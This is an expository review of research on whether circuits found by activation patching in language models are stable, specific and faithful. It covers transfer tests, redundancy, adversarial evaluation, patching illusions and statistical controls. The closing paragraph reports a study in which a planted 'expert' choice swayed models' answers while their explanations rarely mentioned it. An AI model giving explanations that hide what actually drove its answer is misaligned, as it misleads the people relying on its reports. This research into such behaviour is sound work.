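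Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested whether the edges outside the common core help their own band more than others. They added each band's edges to the core and compared the gain in accuracy on that band with the average gain on the other conditions. In Pythia-1.4b, the average gain on the other conditions was 0.733, which is 97 percent of the 0.756 gain on the band itself. The lowest percentage was 81, in Pythia-70m.

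This may not be direct evidence that edges specific to one band also help on other bands, because the gains match the entire gap between the core and the full circuit in all five models. That match suggests that the added edges included many that several bands share. If so, the ratio mostly repeats the transfer result for whole circuits. Edges that appeared in only one condition's circuits added almost no accuracy, and about 1 percent of them turned up in all three of that condition's circuits, so they are probably by-products of the search.

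In another experiment, the researchers took the residual stream at the last position of one prompt, inserted it into another prompt, and checked whether the model produced the first prompt's target. Models above 70 million parameters did so at least 94 percent of the time, and using prompts from different bands changed the rate by at most 0.4 percentage points.

The swap took place at whichever layer worked best, which was layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410m and layer 21 of 24 in Pythia-1.4b. By then the vector may already contain the answer. If so, the experiment shows that the model represents a finished answer in the same form for rare and common words, but reveals little about how the model found it. The transfer tests are better evidence about the copying.

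The models did settle on common words earlier than rare ones, at 61 to 72 percent of the way through their layers compared with 78 to 90 percent. The same computation can apparently finish later for some inputs, which matters when reading the answer from a fixed layer.

### Whether the tests could have detected two mechanisms

A test that never detects a difference would also have given these results, so Bayat Makou and colleagues created a setting with two known mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt. Under one rule, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of the queried word and copy the word after it. Under the other, it had to look up the queried word in a table memorised during training and ignore the rest of the prompt.

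Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing the attention heads from the last three layers damaged copying but not the table rule, while removing the MLPs from those layers damaged the table rule but not copying. So before searching for any circuits, the researchers knew that these six models used different parts for the two rules.

The difference appeared in the search and transfer tests for all six models. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79 and transferred between datasets almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21 and an average accuracy of 0.58 on the other rule's prompts, where guessing would give about 0.5 because the score only compared the two rules' answers. Adding the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

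This control shows that the tests can detect two mechanisms that depend on largely separate components. It is an easy case, since one rule needs attention heads and the other needs MLPs. The control does not show that the tests would detect two mechanisms that share most of their parts and differ in one step, as might occur in a large pretrained model.

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main analysis on subject–verb agreement, again with 75 circuits. Each prompt had a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, and the model chose between "is" and "are". Among the three bands they could match for word length, the average advantage on the home band was at most 1.9 percentage points, and it was statistically significant only in Pythia-410m. Edges found in most conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Overlap between bands was about the same as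 within them, so there was little specialisation to explain.

The asymmetry from the copying task did not appear in this task. Circuits for rarer subjects were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models the circuits for common subjects transferred better. This fits the explanation based on size. The researchers did not repeat the swap of representations or the comparison of evaluation methods on this task.

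The pretrained models are also all small and from one family. In addition, ACDC kept or removed each edge at all positions in the prompt together. If rare words used an edge at one position and common words used it at another, a transferred circuit would keep the edge at both and pass the test. When Nikankin and colleagues separated positions, they found that the parts that process a list or picture did not transfer at all.

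Word frequency is also a mild change compared with a new language or answer format. The only other change that Bayat Makou and colleagues tried successfully was removing the ten distractors. In Pythia-160m, the circuits for the short and long prompts overlapped by 0.54, and each lost 2 to 4 percentage points on the other's data. These results disprove the general rule that different circuits mean different mechanisms, but they cannot show which explanation is right for template-specific circuits, where at least one transfer test failed.

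### Keeping whole components in the test

The result of a transfer test depends on what counts as part of the circuit. Suppose a circuit includes the edge from head A to head B, but none of A's other edges. A strict test sends A's clean activation to B and its corrupted activation everywhere else. A more lenient test counts all of A as part of the circuit and sends its clean activation to every later component. Bayat Makou and colleagues call these edge-level and source-level evaluation.

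The choice of test greatly affected the accuracy of the core common to all five conditions. In the strict test, its accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 across the models. The lenient test raised it by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70m and by 85 in Pythia-1.4b. The core contained less than half of each circuit's edges in the larger models, but it touched 48 to 91 percent of the circuit's components. The lenient test kept all the outputs of those components, which restored many connections that the search had discarded.

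The lenient test is the natural one for a list of attention heads, because the claim is about whole heads. A high score means that the heads are sufficient with all their outgoing connections intact, but it does not confirm the few edges drawn between them in a diagram. A comparison of two kinds of data by this test could also find that every circuit works on both, only because the test restores the connections in which the circuits differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend reporting the strict score as the main result and the lenient score as an upper bound.

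### Redundancy and backup heads

One reason a search can return different circuits is that models have backup components. Wang and colleagues found backup name movers in GPT-2 small. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues later described a similar effect in whole layers in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). When they removed one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a model during training and so might teach it to cope with missing ones. Later studies of the subject include *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026).

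Redundancy makes the results of a search depend on details unrelated to the model's computation, such as the order in which the search tests the edges. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) kept the model, task and threshold fixed and changed only the order in which ACDC visited the heads within each layer. Heads are numbered arbitrarily, so there is no correct order. The resulting circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small had 353 edges on average. Of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 174 appeared in all of them.

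Changing the scoring method can alter which components are selected more than changing the task does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared EAP-IG with another attribution method, RelP, on five models. The two methods' component sets for the same task had a Jaccard index of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. If different components always meant a different mechanism, switching methods on one task would appear to change the mechanism more than switching tasks. Some of the similarity between tasks may come from MLPs, which were heavily overrepresented in the circuits.

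Backup heads also complicate the word "mechanism". A backup head contributes only when another head is missing, so it plays no part in the normal computation, but it can appear in a circuit if the search removes the usual head first. The circuit would then do the same copying step using a different head from the intact model.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

In a small enough network, researchers can count every circuit that performs a task. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They then ran every possible circuit by itself, and 85 performed the task perfectly.

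They also looked for ways to interpret each circuit as a series of logic gates. Exclusive or can be described in several ways, such as "A or B, and not both" and "A without B, or B without A", which always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps. A valid interpretation had to match the activations of every neuron in the circuit. The 85 circuits had an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

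More data would not reduce this number much, because the two inputs have only four combinations and the researchers had already tested all of them, with some added noise. They therefore cannot identify which explanation is correct from such data.

As the width of the hidden layers rose from two to five neurons, the median number of interpretations of circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several logic functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. Language models are far larger than these networks but also perform far more tasks, so the experiment does not show which effect is stronger in them. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation.

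Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique, since someone who only wants to predict or control a model could accept any explanation that lets them do so reliably. This is reasonable as long as the data stay the same. But explanations that agree on all the data used to find them can give different predictions on other data, so a user who moves to a new kind of data may again have to choose between them.

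### Two circuits with 4 percent overlap

Chen and colleagues looked for the same problem in GPT-2 small. They used training to search for a circuit that performs the indirect-object task when every edge outside it is set to zero. They then ran the search again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt. They shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.041. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46.

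Repeating the search 20 times from random starting points, without the penalty, gave circuits of 987 edges on average, and only 20 edges were common to all of them. This small overlap overstates the disagreement, because an edge has to appear in every circuit to count. An edge with a 90 percent chance of appearing in each circuit has only a 12 percent chance of appearing in all 20. The common edges also matter to the task. When Chen and colleagues intersected circuits found with the penalty, the 11 edges that remained still ranked the right name higher more than 90 percent of the time.

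Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains many mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation, unlike backup heads. But removing the first of their two circuits reduced the model's accuracy to 46 percent, slightly worse than guessing between the names, even though 93 percent of the second circuit's edges were still in place. The second circuit could perform the task alone, but its remaining edges did not keep the model accurate. The 96 edges shared by both circuits may have been essential, or other edges may have interfered.

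The search also selects from more than 32,000 edges to make one name more likely than the other, so it could assemble a solution that the full model does not use. The smallest circuit that Chen and colleagues found suggests how this might happen. It has only three edges, running from the input through the first MLP and head 10.7 to the output, and is right 86.7 percent of the time.

Wang and colleagues classified head 10.7 as a negative name mover, which lowers the scores of the names it attends to. The three-edge circuit keeps the input that determines what the head reads but cuts the inputs that determine where it attends. The head therefore probably gives every position about the same weight. It would then lower the score of a name that occurs twice two times, leaving the other name ahead. If this is right, the circuit solves the task by counting names, whereas the name movers copy the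 remaining name.

High accuracy on the same sentences is therefore too weak a test of whether two circuits perform the same computation. A sentence that repeats both names would be more informative, because counting names would no longer single one out. Whether an edge appears indispensable also depends on how researchers define the task. When Chen and colleagues banned the three edges, their search failed on the mixed indirect-object prompts but succeeded when they searched separately for each order of the names.

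### Addition problems of different lengths

In other experiments, changes in the circuit did accompany changes in the model's performance. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. For each type, Sun patched the roughly 79,000 edges of Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, and ranked them all by their effect. A high correlation between two rankings meant that the same edges mattered for both types.

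The problem types formed about five groups at a correlation cut-off of 0.6. Problems with a longer first number were in a different group from those with a longer second number, although the order doesn't affect the sum. The model was also more accurate when the first number was longer, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. Accuracy declined smoothly within groups as the numbers grew, but it could change sharply between groups.

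Sun takes this as a sign that the model does not apply one general method of addition. A model that had learned that order doesn't matter could use the same circuit for 8-digit plus 2-digit problems and for 2-digit plus 8-digit ones. On this view, how stable a circuit is across inputs helps predict whether a model will generalise. Sun reports related findings for Boolean expressions and questions about sports.

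The different rankings are hard to dismiss as noise from the search because they are linked to accuracy, but that link does not establish two mechanisms. If a model gets most problems of one type wrong, patching measures the parts involved in failed attempts, and the ranking could change because the model fails rather than the other way round. The groups also depend on the cut-off, and at 0.4 all 64 types formed a single group. A more direct test would be to run the leading edges for one order of the numbers on problems with the other order.

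### The same repeated text from different prompts

Different mechanisms can also produce exactly the same words. Language models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase, and Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, compared two ways of getting Pythia-1.4b to do this. The first set of prompts contained openings of ordinary sentences after which the model fell into a loop. The second set contained each looping phrase written out twice, so that the model continued the same loop.

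The model was confident from the start when the loop followed ordinary text. When the loop followed the copied phrases, the model's confidence started low and rose sharply around the second repetition. The researchers trained a mapping from each head's output to scores for the next token. Heads 4.4 and 9.9 raised the scores for the repeated phrase in both settings. Head 8.12 raised them after ordinary text but lowered them after the copied phrases. Head 10.2 contributed mainly after the copied phrases.

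Mahaut and Franzon then sampled at random from several likely tokens instead of always taking the most likely one. After several copied repetitions, the model usually kept the same phrase. After ordinary text, it still repeated itself but often switched to a different phrase. They conclude that the mechanisms sustaining repetition in the two settings are at least partly independent. After ordinary text, the two heads common to both settings became active later, once the phrase had occurred twice, so the model may begin with one mechanism and start using the other as the loop continues.

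This is better evidence for different mechanisms than a list of heads alone, because random sampling also affected the model differently. But the difference in confidence partly explains that effect, so the two findings are not independent. The study did not patch or remove the heads, so it does not show how much they cause the repetition.

A standard patching study could have missed the distinction, because averaging scores over a dataset always produces a single circuit, as *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out. If a dataset mixed both kinds of looping prompt, a head like 8.12, which helps in one and hinders in the other, could have an average effect near zero.

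## Why stable heads are not enough

If patching returned the same heads for every sample, wording and format, the second step of the argument against relying on an explanation would no longer hold. The explanation could still be wrong, because patching could make the same error every time, just as a bathroom scale can read two kilograms too high every morning.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false findings in the field, distinguishes variation across datasets and settings from other ways an explanation can fail. An explanation can vary little and still fit the model poorly, fit no better than an incompatible explanation, or rely on a measurement of something other than what it claims. Repeating the search on new prompts mainly detects variation.

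### Parts that recur in every task

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested whether the components that recur within a task are specific to that task. It used five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, easy science questions, and hard science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the study scored every component (an attention head or a whole MLP) and listed the top 10 percent. The task's circuit consisted of the components on at least half of these lists. The study then repeated the procedure for single MLP neurons.

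To measure specificity, they set a task's circuit to zero and measured the drop in the model's accuracy on that task, in percentage points. They then subtracted the average drop on the same task when they removed the other five tasks' circuits instead. If removing the addition circuit lowered accuracy on addition by 50 points and removing the others lowered it by 20 on average, the gap would be 30. The table gives the results with EAP-IG scores.

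| Unit | Median share of a prompt's list that is in the task's circuit | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

The component circuits recurred reliably, and for most tasks, removing the task's circuit did more damage than removing random components. But removing another task's circuit did about as much damage as removing the task's own. The neuron circuits were far more specific to their tasks, though few neurons recurred from prompt to prompt.

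Much of the stability comes from the MLPs. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLPs, so a list of the top 10 percent has about 24 components. On addition prompts, an average of 23.7 of these were MLPs. Any two lists of 24 from the same 26 MLPs share at least 22, so once the MLPs outrank the heads, the lists will overlap heavily whatever the prompts are.

This also weakens the specificity test, because a model that loses nearly all its MLPs will probably fail at most tasks, even if the few heads in each circuit are specific to one. A further test therefore compared circuits in pairs and removed only the components found in one of the two. For most tasks, this had little effect or harmed the other tasks about as much as the circuit's own. The exception was addition, where removing the circuit's exclusive components reduced accuracy by 95 percent, compared with 25 percent on the other tasks, so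 some component circuits do contain parts specific to their task.

The evidence about attention heads is thinner. In Llama-3.2-3B, only three of the 17 components that appeared in all six circuits were heads. In head 4.10, 76 percent of the attention went to the marker at the start of the text. Head 15.18 attended mostly to the body of the prompt, often to the tokens the task was about. In that head, 34 percent of the attention went to the digits in addition, 47 percent to the truth values in Boolean logic and 47 percent to the names in indirect-object prompts.

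Testing head 15.18 on a different task shows that its role is broader than looking for names. A researcher who studied only indirect-object prompts could have missed this, and new samples and paraphrases would not have revealed it, because they also contain names. The attention figures come from 16 prompts per task and do not establish what the head contributes to the answer.

General-purpose heads can still perform real steps in a computation. The researchers suggest that models may reuse operations such as retrieving a word from the prompt, and that this reuse may help them generalise. If so, an explanation that lists such a head is incomplete rather than false, because it does not distinguish the task from others that use the same operation.

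Recurring parts may reflect the template more than the task. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers repeated the analysis with features, which are patterns that a separate network learns to identify in the model's activations. On the indirect-object task, 256 features appeared on at least half of the prompts' lists, yet removing them all left accuracy at 100 percent. Removing each prompt's own top 10 percent, roughly 1,000 to 3,000 features, made the correct name at least 160,000 times less likely, though this larger effect is partly due to the greater number of features removed. The researchers conclude that the recurring features encode the template, while the features that determine the name differ between prompts. If they are right, keeping only the stable features would discard the ones that determine the answer.

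### Good averages and bad cases

Averages over many prompts are stable, but they can hide failures on particular ones. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which published circuits differ most from the full model. They tested the indirect-object and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small, and a four-layer model's circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions.

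They measured error by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the circuit and the model give to every possible next token. It is 0 when the two agree exactly and has no upper limit. Everything outside the circuit received activations from a corrupted prompt. In the main experiment, they paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, so the two prompts in a pair could differ in place and object as well as names. They also tested matched pairs, which for the indirect-object task differed only in the names.

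| Circuit | Mean error, matched pairs | Mean error, all combinations | Largest error, all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.59 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 1.38 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

Even with matched pairs, the worst error for the indirect-object circuit was about 8.8, more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. In the worst of these cases, the circuit confidently predicted the giver's name or a name from the corrupted prompt. The greater-than circuit was more robust. Its most likely answer matched the model's in all ten of its worst cases from the main experiment.

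In Wang and colleagues' account of the indirect-object circuit, no step depends on the place or object, so changing them should make little difference if the account is complete. The gap between the first two columns suggests that it isn't. However, KL divergence is a stricter measure than the original claim requires. The account was meant to explain why the model gives one name a higher probability than the other, while KL divergence also rises when the circuit predicts "them" or "the" instead of a name. In two of the ten worst pairs from the main experiment, the circuit still ranked the right name first.

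Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst prompts involved a kiss or a necklace, and suggest that parts outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Another possible explanation is that these parts carry information about gender, which the corrupted prompt replaces. In all ten of the worst pairs, the right answer is a name usually given to women, such as Tiffany or Erica, while the giver and everyone in the corrupted prompt have names usually given to men. Testing romantic objects with other combinations of names would help separate the two explanations.

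Random testing can limit how common such failures are. If a proportion p of pairs have errors below some level, the chance that at least one of n random pairs reaches that level is

1 − pⁿ

For p = 0.95 and n = 59, there is a 95 percent chance that the largest error in the 59 random pairs is at least as large as the 95th percentile of error across all pairs. Detecting rare failures takes much larger samples. Even a sample of 1,000 random pairs has a 37 percent chance of missing a failure that affects one pair in 1,000. The calculation also applies only to the kind of data sampled, so it gives no guarantee for prompts from elsewhere.

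### How the ablation changes the score

Faithfulness tests ablate everything outside the circuit, replacing it with zeros, averages or corrupted activations, depending on the test. *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports that seemingly minor choices of this sort can change the score considerably. It concludes that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation used to test it.

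Suppose a head outside the indirect-object circuit raises the scores of names, whichever names the sentence contains. Replacing the head's activation with its average preserves this effect, so the circuit only has to choose between the two names. Replacing it with zeros removes the effect, so the circuit also has to establish that the answer is a name. The same circuit could therefore pass a test that uses averages and fail one that uses zeros. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping all of a component's outputs, instead of only selected edges, can also raise the circuit's score.

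Some results hold when the ablation method changes. When *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* replaced activations with averages instead of zeros, the accuracy losses from removing component circuits correlated at 0.97 with the original losses. The average specificity gap under EAP-IG rose only from 0.7 to 1.6 points. The paper's main conclusion therefore doesn't depend on this choice, although a circuit's exact score may.

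### Dividing by a small effect

Miller and colleagues also found that a circuit with a good average score can have very different scores on single prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* offers a mostly reassuring explanation. A model's effect here is the change in its output score when the corrupted prompt is replaced with the clean one. The relative error of a circuit is

|circuit's effect − model's effect| / |model's effect|

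In the invented example below, the circuit makes the same absolute error on both prompts.

| Prompt | Model's effect | Circuit's effect | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 10% |
| B | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 200% |

The researchers found this pattern in GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement. They searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, so the extreme scores could not have come from averaging over prompts that need different edges. One prompt still had a relative error of about 20, or 2,000 percent, while most others from its template had low errors. Prompts with smaller effects tended to have larger relative errors but smaller absolute errors.

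The absolute error also shrinks when the effect does, so dividing by a smaller effect does not fully explain the pattern. The researchers found that the error shrinks more slowly than the effect, because the most important edges lose a larger share of their contribution than the minor ones. Suppose three edges contribute 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10 on one prompt, and 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03 on another. A circuit with only the first edge misses 0.20 of a total effect of 1.00 on the first prompt, or 20 percent, and 0.06 of 0.10 on the second, or 60 percent.

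A small absolute error can still matter to someone predicting the model's behaviour on borderline inputs, where the model is close to undecided. If the circuit's effect on prompt B were −0.05 instead of 0.15, the absolute error would again be 0.10, but the change of prompt would shift the circuit's output in the opposite direction from the model's.

Averaging the effects before dividing can let errors on different prompts cancel. In the table, the model's effects and the circuit's effects both add up to 1.05, so the circuit looks perfectly faithful even though it is wrong on both prompts. Reporting the average absolute error, which is 0.10 here, avoids both the cancellation and the inflated percentage.

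Small effects also do not explain the worst cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found. The KL divergence does not divide by the model's effect, and the model clearly favored one answer on those prompts. In the worst case, the model's logit was 19.60 for "Tiffany" and 14.24 for the next candidate, but "Tiffany" was not among the circuit's top three answers.

### Patching part of an activation

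When the same head keeps appearing, researchers often look next for the information it carries. They can do this by patching only one direction in an activation, meaning a particular combination of its numbers, and leaving the rest unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that such a patch can change the output through a pathway the model does not normally use.

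A tiny network modelled on their example receives a number x and has three internal units. Units a and c both equal x, unit b is always 0, and the output is 2b + c. Unit a has no influence on the output and b is dormant, so only c carries x to the output.

If we now run the network on 1 and patch in the sum a + b from a run on 3, while keeping the difference a − b at 1, the sum becomes 3, so a becomes 2 and b becomes 1. The output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as for an input of 3. The patch worked by switching on b, which is never active in normal use, even though the result makes it look as if the network stores its input in a + b.

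The patch works for every pair of inputs, so testing more data would only make the false explanation look more reliable. If we instead replace a and b in full, they become 3 and 0, their actual values when the input is 3, and the output stays at 1, which exposes the error. Whole-head patching gives similar protection within the head, because all of the head's numbers come from the same run. But the rest of the model's activations still come from the other run, so later layers can receive combinations that never occur normally.

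Makelov and colleagues reported such illusions in the indirect-object task and in factual recall. They also reported a case where patching a direction did find the right feature. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and tested the directions. The reply casts doubt on how common the problem is, but the tiny network still shows that a successful patch is not enough to locate the information.

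### Findings where there is nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested a great many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5 percent threshold, 1,000 tests on noise produce about 50 false findings.

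*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, after replacing its learned weights with random ones. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, many measurements of the model's activations correlated with whether the review was positive. These correlations were weak enough that a correction for multiple tests should remove them.

The second demonstration is harder to dismiss because a simple classifier trained on the activations could predict whether a review was positive, with some success on sentences it had not seen. Random weights scramble the words of a sentence without erasing them, so a classifier can learn which scrambled words tend to occur in positive reviews. Its predictions are real and repeatable even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

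Neither demonstration uses patching, though the paper cites other work that found circuits in random networks. Stability would offer little protection in random networks either. Their weights are still fixed, so every head has a definite average effect, and with enough prompts the same ten heads should rank highest each time. Their effects might be tiny, but scaling can hide this. If the clean and corrupted scores differ by 0.002 and one head restores 0.001, its scaled effect is 0.5. Checking first that the model can do the task, as Wang and colleagues did, rules out this extreme case.

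The paper proposes running the same analysis on the trained model and on copies with random weights. If the trained model gives a stronger result than all 20 random copies, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. For classifiers like the one above, this comparison removed some false findings and made others much smaller. Copies with only some layers randomised, or versions saved early in training, can serve as stricter comparisons.

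The study of six tasks includes such early versions of a model called OLMo-2-1B. This time a component had to appear on 95 percent of a task's lists to count as recurring. Recurring components made up 44 to 67 percent of a prompt's list during the first 32 billion of about 4 trillion training tokens, when the model was still close to guessing on addition, science and colour questions. The share then fell, so the components recurred most reliably before the model could do the task. Late in training, accuracy on the colour questions jumped from 38 to as much as 98 percent, but the recurring share for that task reached only 30 to 33 percent.

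## What evidence would justify relying on an explanation

Suppose a researcher has explained how a bilingual language model completes the English shop sentences and wants to use the explanation for French sentences. Together, the six tests in the table would make a good case for doing so. Finding the same heads in every English sample would not. The order of the tests matters because a failure in an early test makes the later results hard to interpret.

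| Test | What a pass makes unlikely |
|---|---|
| State the population of inputs and the counterfactual | The claim changes its meaning between studies |
| Repeat the search on resampled data | The list is an accident of one sample |
| Compare with other components of equal number | Almost any components would have done as well |
| Run the fixed explanation on a held-out kind of data | The explanation works only on the original data |
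| Predict the result of a new intervention | Another account of the heads' roles fits equally well |
| Search for inputs that break the explanation | Failures are common or easy to find |

### The population, the counterfactual and the assumptions

A patching score depends on the prompts and interventions used to produce it, so a claim based on the score has to state both. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) shows how much the choice of interventions can matter. A small network for reading handwritten digits had 512 units in one layer, and a simplified version kept the 256 whose activity varied most. Asiaee replaced some of these units' activations in both networks with values from another image, then checked whether the networks still gave the same answer. When each unit had a 10 percent chance of replacement, the networks agreed 99 percent of the time. At a 50 percent chance,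 they agreed 69 percent of the time, so the simplified network is a good explanation only under mild interventions.

To be complete, the claims about the shop sentences and about French would each need to include the templates, the corruption, the patching direction and the score.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want papers to disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims too, as economists do. They ask for five things. The abstract should say whether the claim is causal and name the strategy that supports it. The main text should list the assumptions, test each core assumption or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail. For activation patching, they name three assumptions:

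- The chosen components account for all the causal routes to the behaviour.
- Patching does not switch on routes that are normally dormant.
- The score captures the behaviour in question.

Changing the data can invalidate any of these. In a multiple-choice question, for example, the logit difference between two names no longer measures the model's answer, because the answer is a letter.

Lin and Liu found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of the ten papers they examined. They report the same for another 30 papers, but the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, where such a section would not appear. The audit of ten papers also records no test in Wang and colleagues' paper that could have counted against its assumptions, although Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete and reported that it was not. The audit is therefore better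 evidence that papers lack a dedicated section on assumptions than that researchers ignore the assumptions.

### Repeated searches

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples, which means about nine of every ten members are shared. Their own circuits fell well below this threshold on average. They based the threshold on edges, so a threshold for heads would need to allow for more chance overlap. If a circuit falls short, they ask researchers only to report it with caveats, not to discard it. They also recommend reporting how much the circuit's error varies and how the circuit changes with the corruption and the settings.

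A researcher who wants to monitor a particular head needs to know how often that head appears on the list, which an average of 0.8 does not show. The same average could come from nine heads that always appear and a tenth that always differs, or from a group of heads that are each missing about one time in nine.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, judge each component separately. Their method deletes each example in a dataset with a fixed probability, runs an ordinary circuit search on the remaining examples, and repeats this 1,000 times. In their main image experiments, the method includes a component in the circuit if, with high confidence, the search selects it more than 95 percent of the time. It rejects a component if the search leaves it out that consistently. Otherwise it abstains, and the component also stays out of the circuit.

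This procedure gives a guarantee about small changes to the dataset. Suppose the deletion probability is 60 percent and someone replaces one image. In 60 percent of the runs, the procedure would have deleted that image anyway, so the replacement makes no difference. Only the other 40 percent of runs can change. A component that the search selected in 95 percent of runs must therefore still appear in at least 55 percent, which is a majority. With r changes, all the affected examples drop out together with probability pʳ, where p is the deletion probability. If τ is the required share of runs, the majority is safe as long as

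τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 0.5, or r ≤ ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p

For τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the limit is 1.17, so the guarantee covers one added, removed or replaced image.

Anani and colleagues say that the certified circuit stays the same under such changes, but their proof shows only that each component keeps its majority. A component that fell from 95 to 55 percent would no longer meet the 95 percent requirement, so the full procedure could abstain on that component if rerun on the changed dataset.

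For GPT-2 small, the guarantee covers up to 59 changes to a set of 100 prompts. Reaching this number required deleting each prompt with 99 percent probability, which leaves one prompt on average and none in about 37 percent of runs. The result may therefore depend on how the search handles an empty dataset. The guarantee also does not cover a switch to another language, since replacing 100 English prompts with French ones takes 100 changes.

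Anani and colleagues also measured how well certified circuits work on unusual data, which the guarantee does not cover. The image results below come from ResNet-101, an image classifier without attention heads. The components are channels (basic feature detectors) in ResNet-101 and edges in GPT-2 small.

| Model and test data | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
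| ResNet-101, standard images | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ResNet-101, objects in unusual settings | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ResNet-101, natural images that fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| GPT-2 small, indirect object with long distractions | 79% | 85% | 91% |

On the standard images, the same ones used in the search, the certified circuits needed 34 percent of the channels, while ordinary circuits needed 70 percent. In a vision transformer, the best accuracies of the two kinds of circuit differed by only about 2 percentage points.

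The image scores are less impressive than they look because each circuit belongs to one class of object and is tested only on images of that class. A crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would score 100 percent. A circuit that is right 94 percent of the time when the full model is right 7 percent of the time also does not reproduce the model's behavior. The indirect-object circuit had the same problem with repeated names. Certification removes components that depend on a few examples, but a transfer test still has to compare the circuit with the model.

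### Comparison with other components

A stable list of ten heads is not informative if ten other heads would have done as well. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) test for this statistically by drawing 100 random circuits and counting how many are less faithful to the model than the proposed one. To conclude with 95 percent confidence that the proposed circuit beats at least 90 percent of random circuits, it has to beat at least 96 of the 100, because beating only 90 could be luck.

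Four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers all did better than chance on this test. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small were more faithful than random circuits with 90 percent as many edges as the whole model. A random circuit of that size can still lack edges that the task needs.

Shi and colleagues also devised three stricter tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should outscore each other about equally often.
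- Independence: after the circuit's removal, the scores of the remaining model should be unrelated to those of the full model.
- Minimality: removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one.

Two circuits that researchers had built into transformers passed all three tests, which suggests that the tests are fair. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 percent of the edges from the indirect-object circuit, and about half from the greater-than circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no discrepancy, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often it would miss one.

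Random components are a weak comparison because many heads contribute little to any task. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, recommends comparing the components in an explanation with others of the same kind, in the same layer and with similar general importance. In an invented example, removing the English heads lowers accuracy on French sentences by 40 percentage points, while removing equally important heads from the same layers lowers it by 35. Only 5 points of the drop are specific to the heads in the explanation.

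Eftekharizadeh's own experiment shows how a weak control can mislead. It tested whether models' explanations of their answers draw on what caused those answers. Each prompt said that an expert had chosen a wrong option. This made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, though their explanations rarely mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh then looked for a direction in the activations that encoded which option the expert had chosen.

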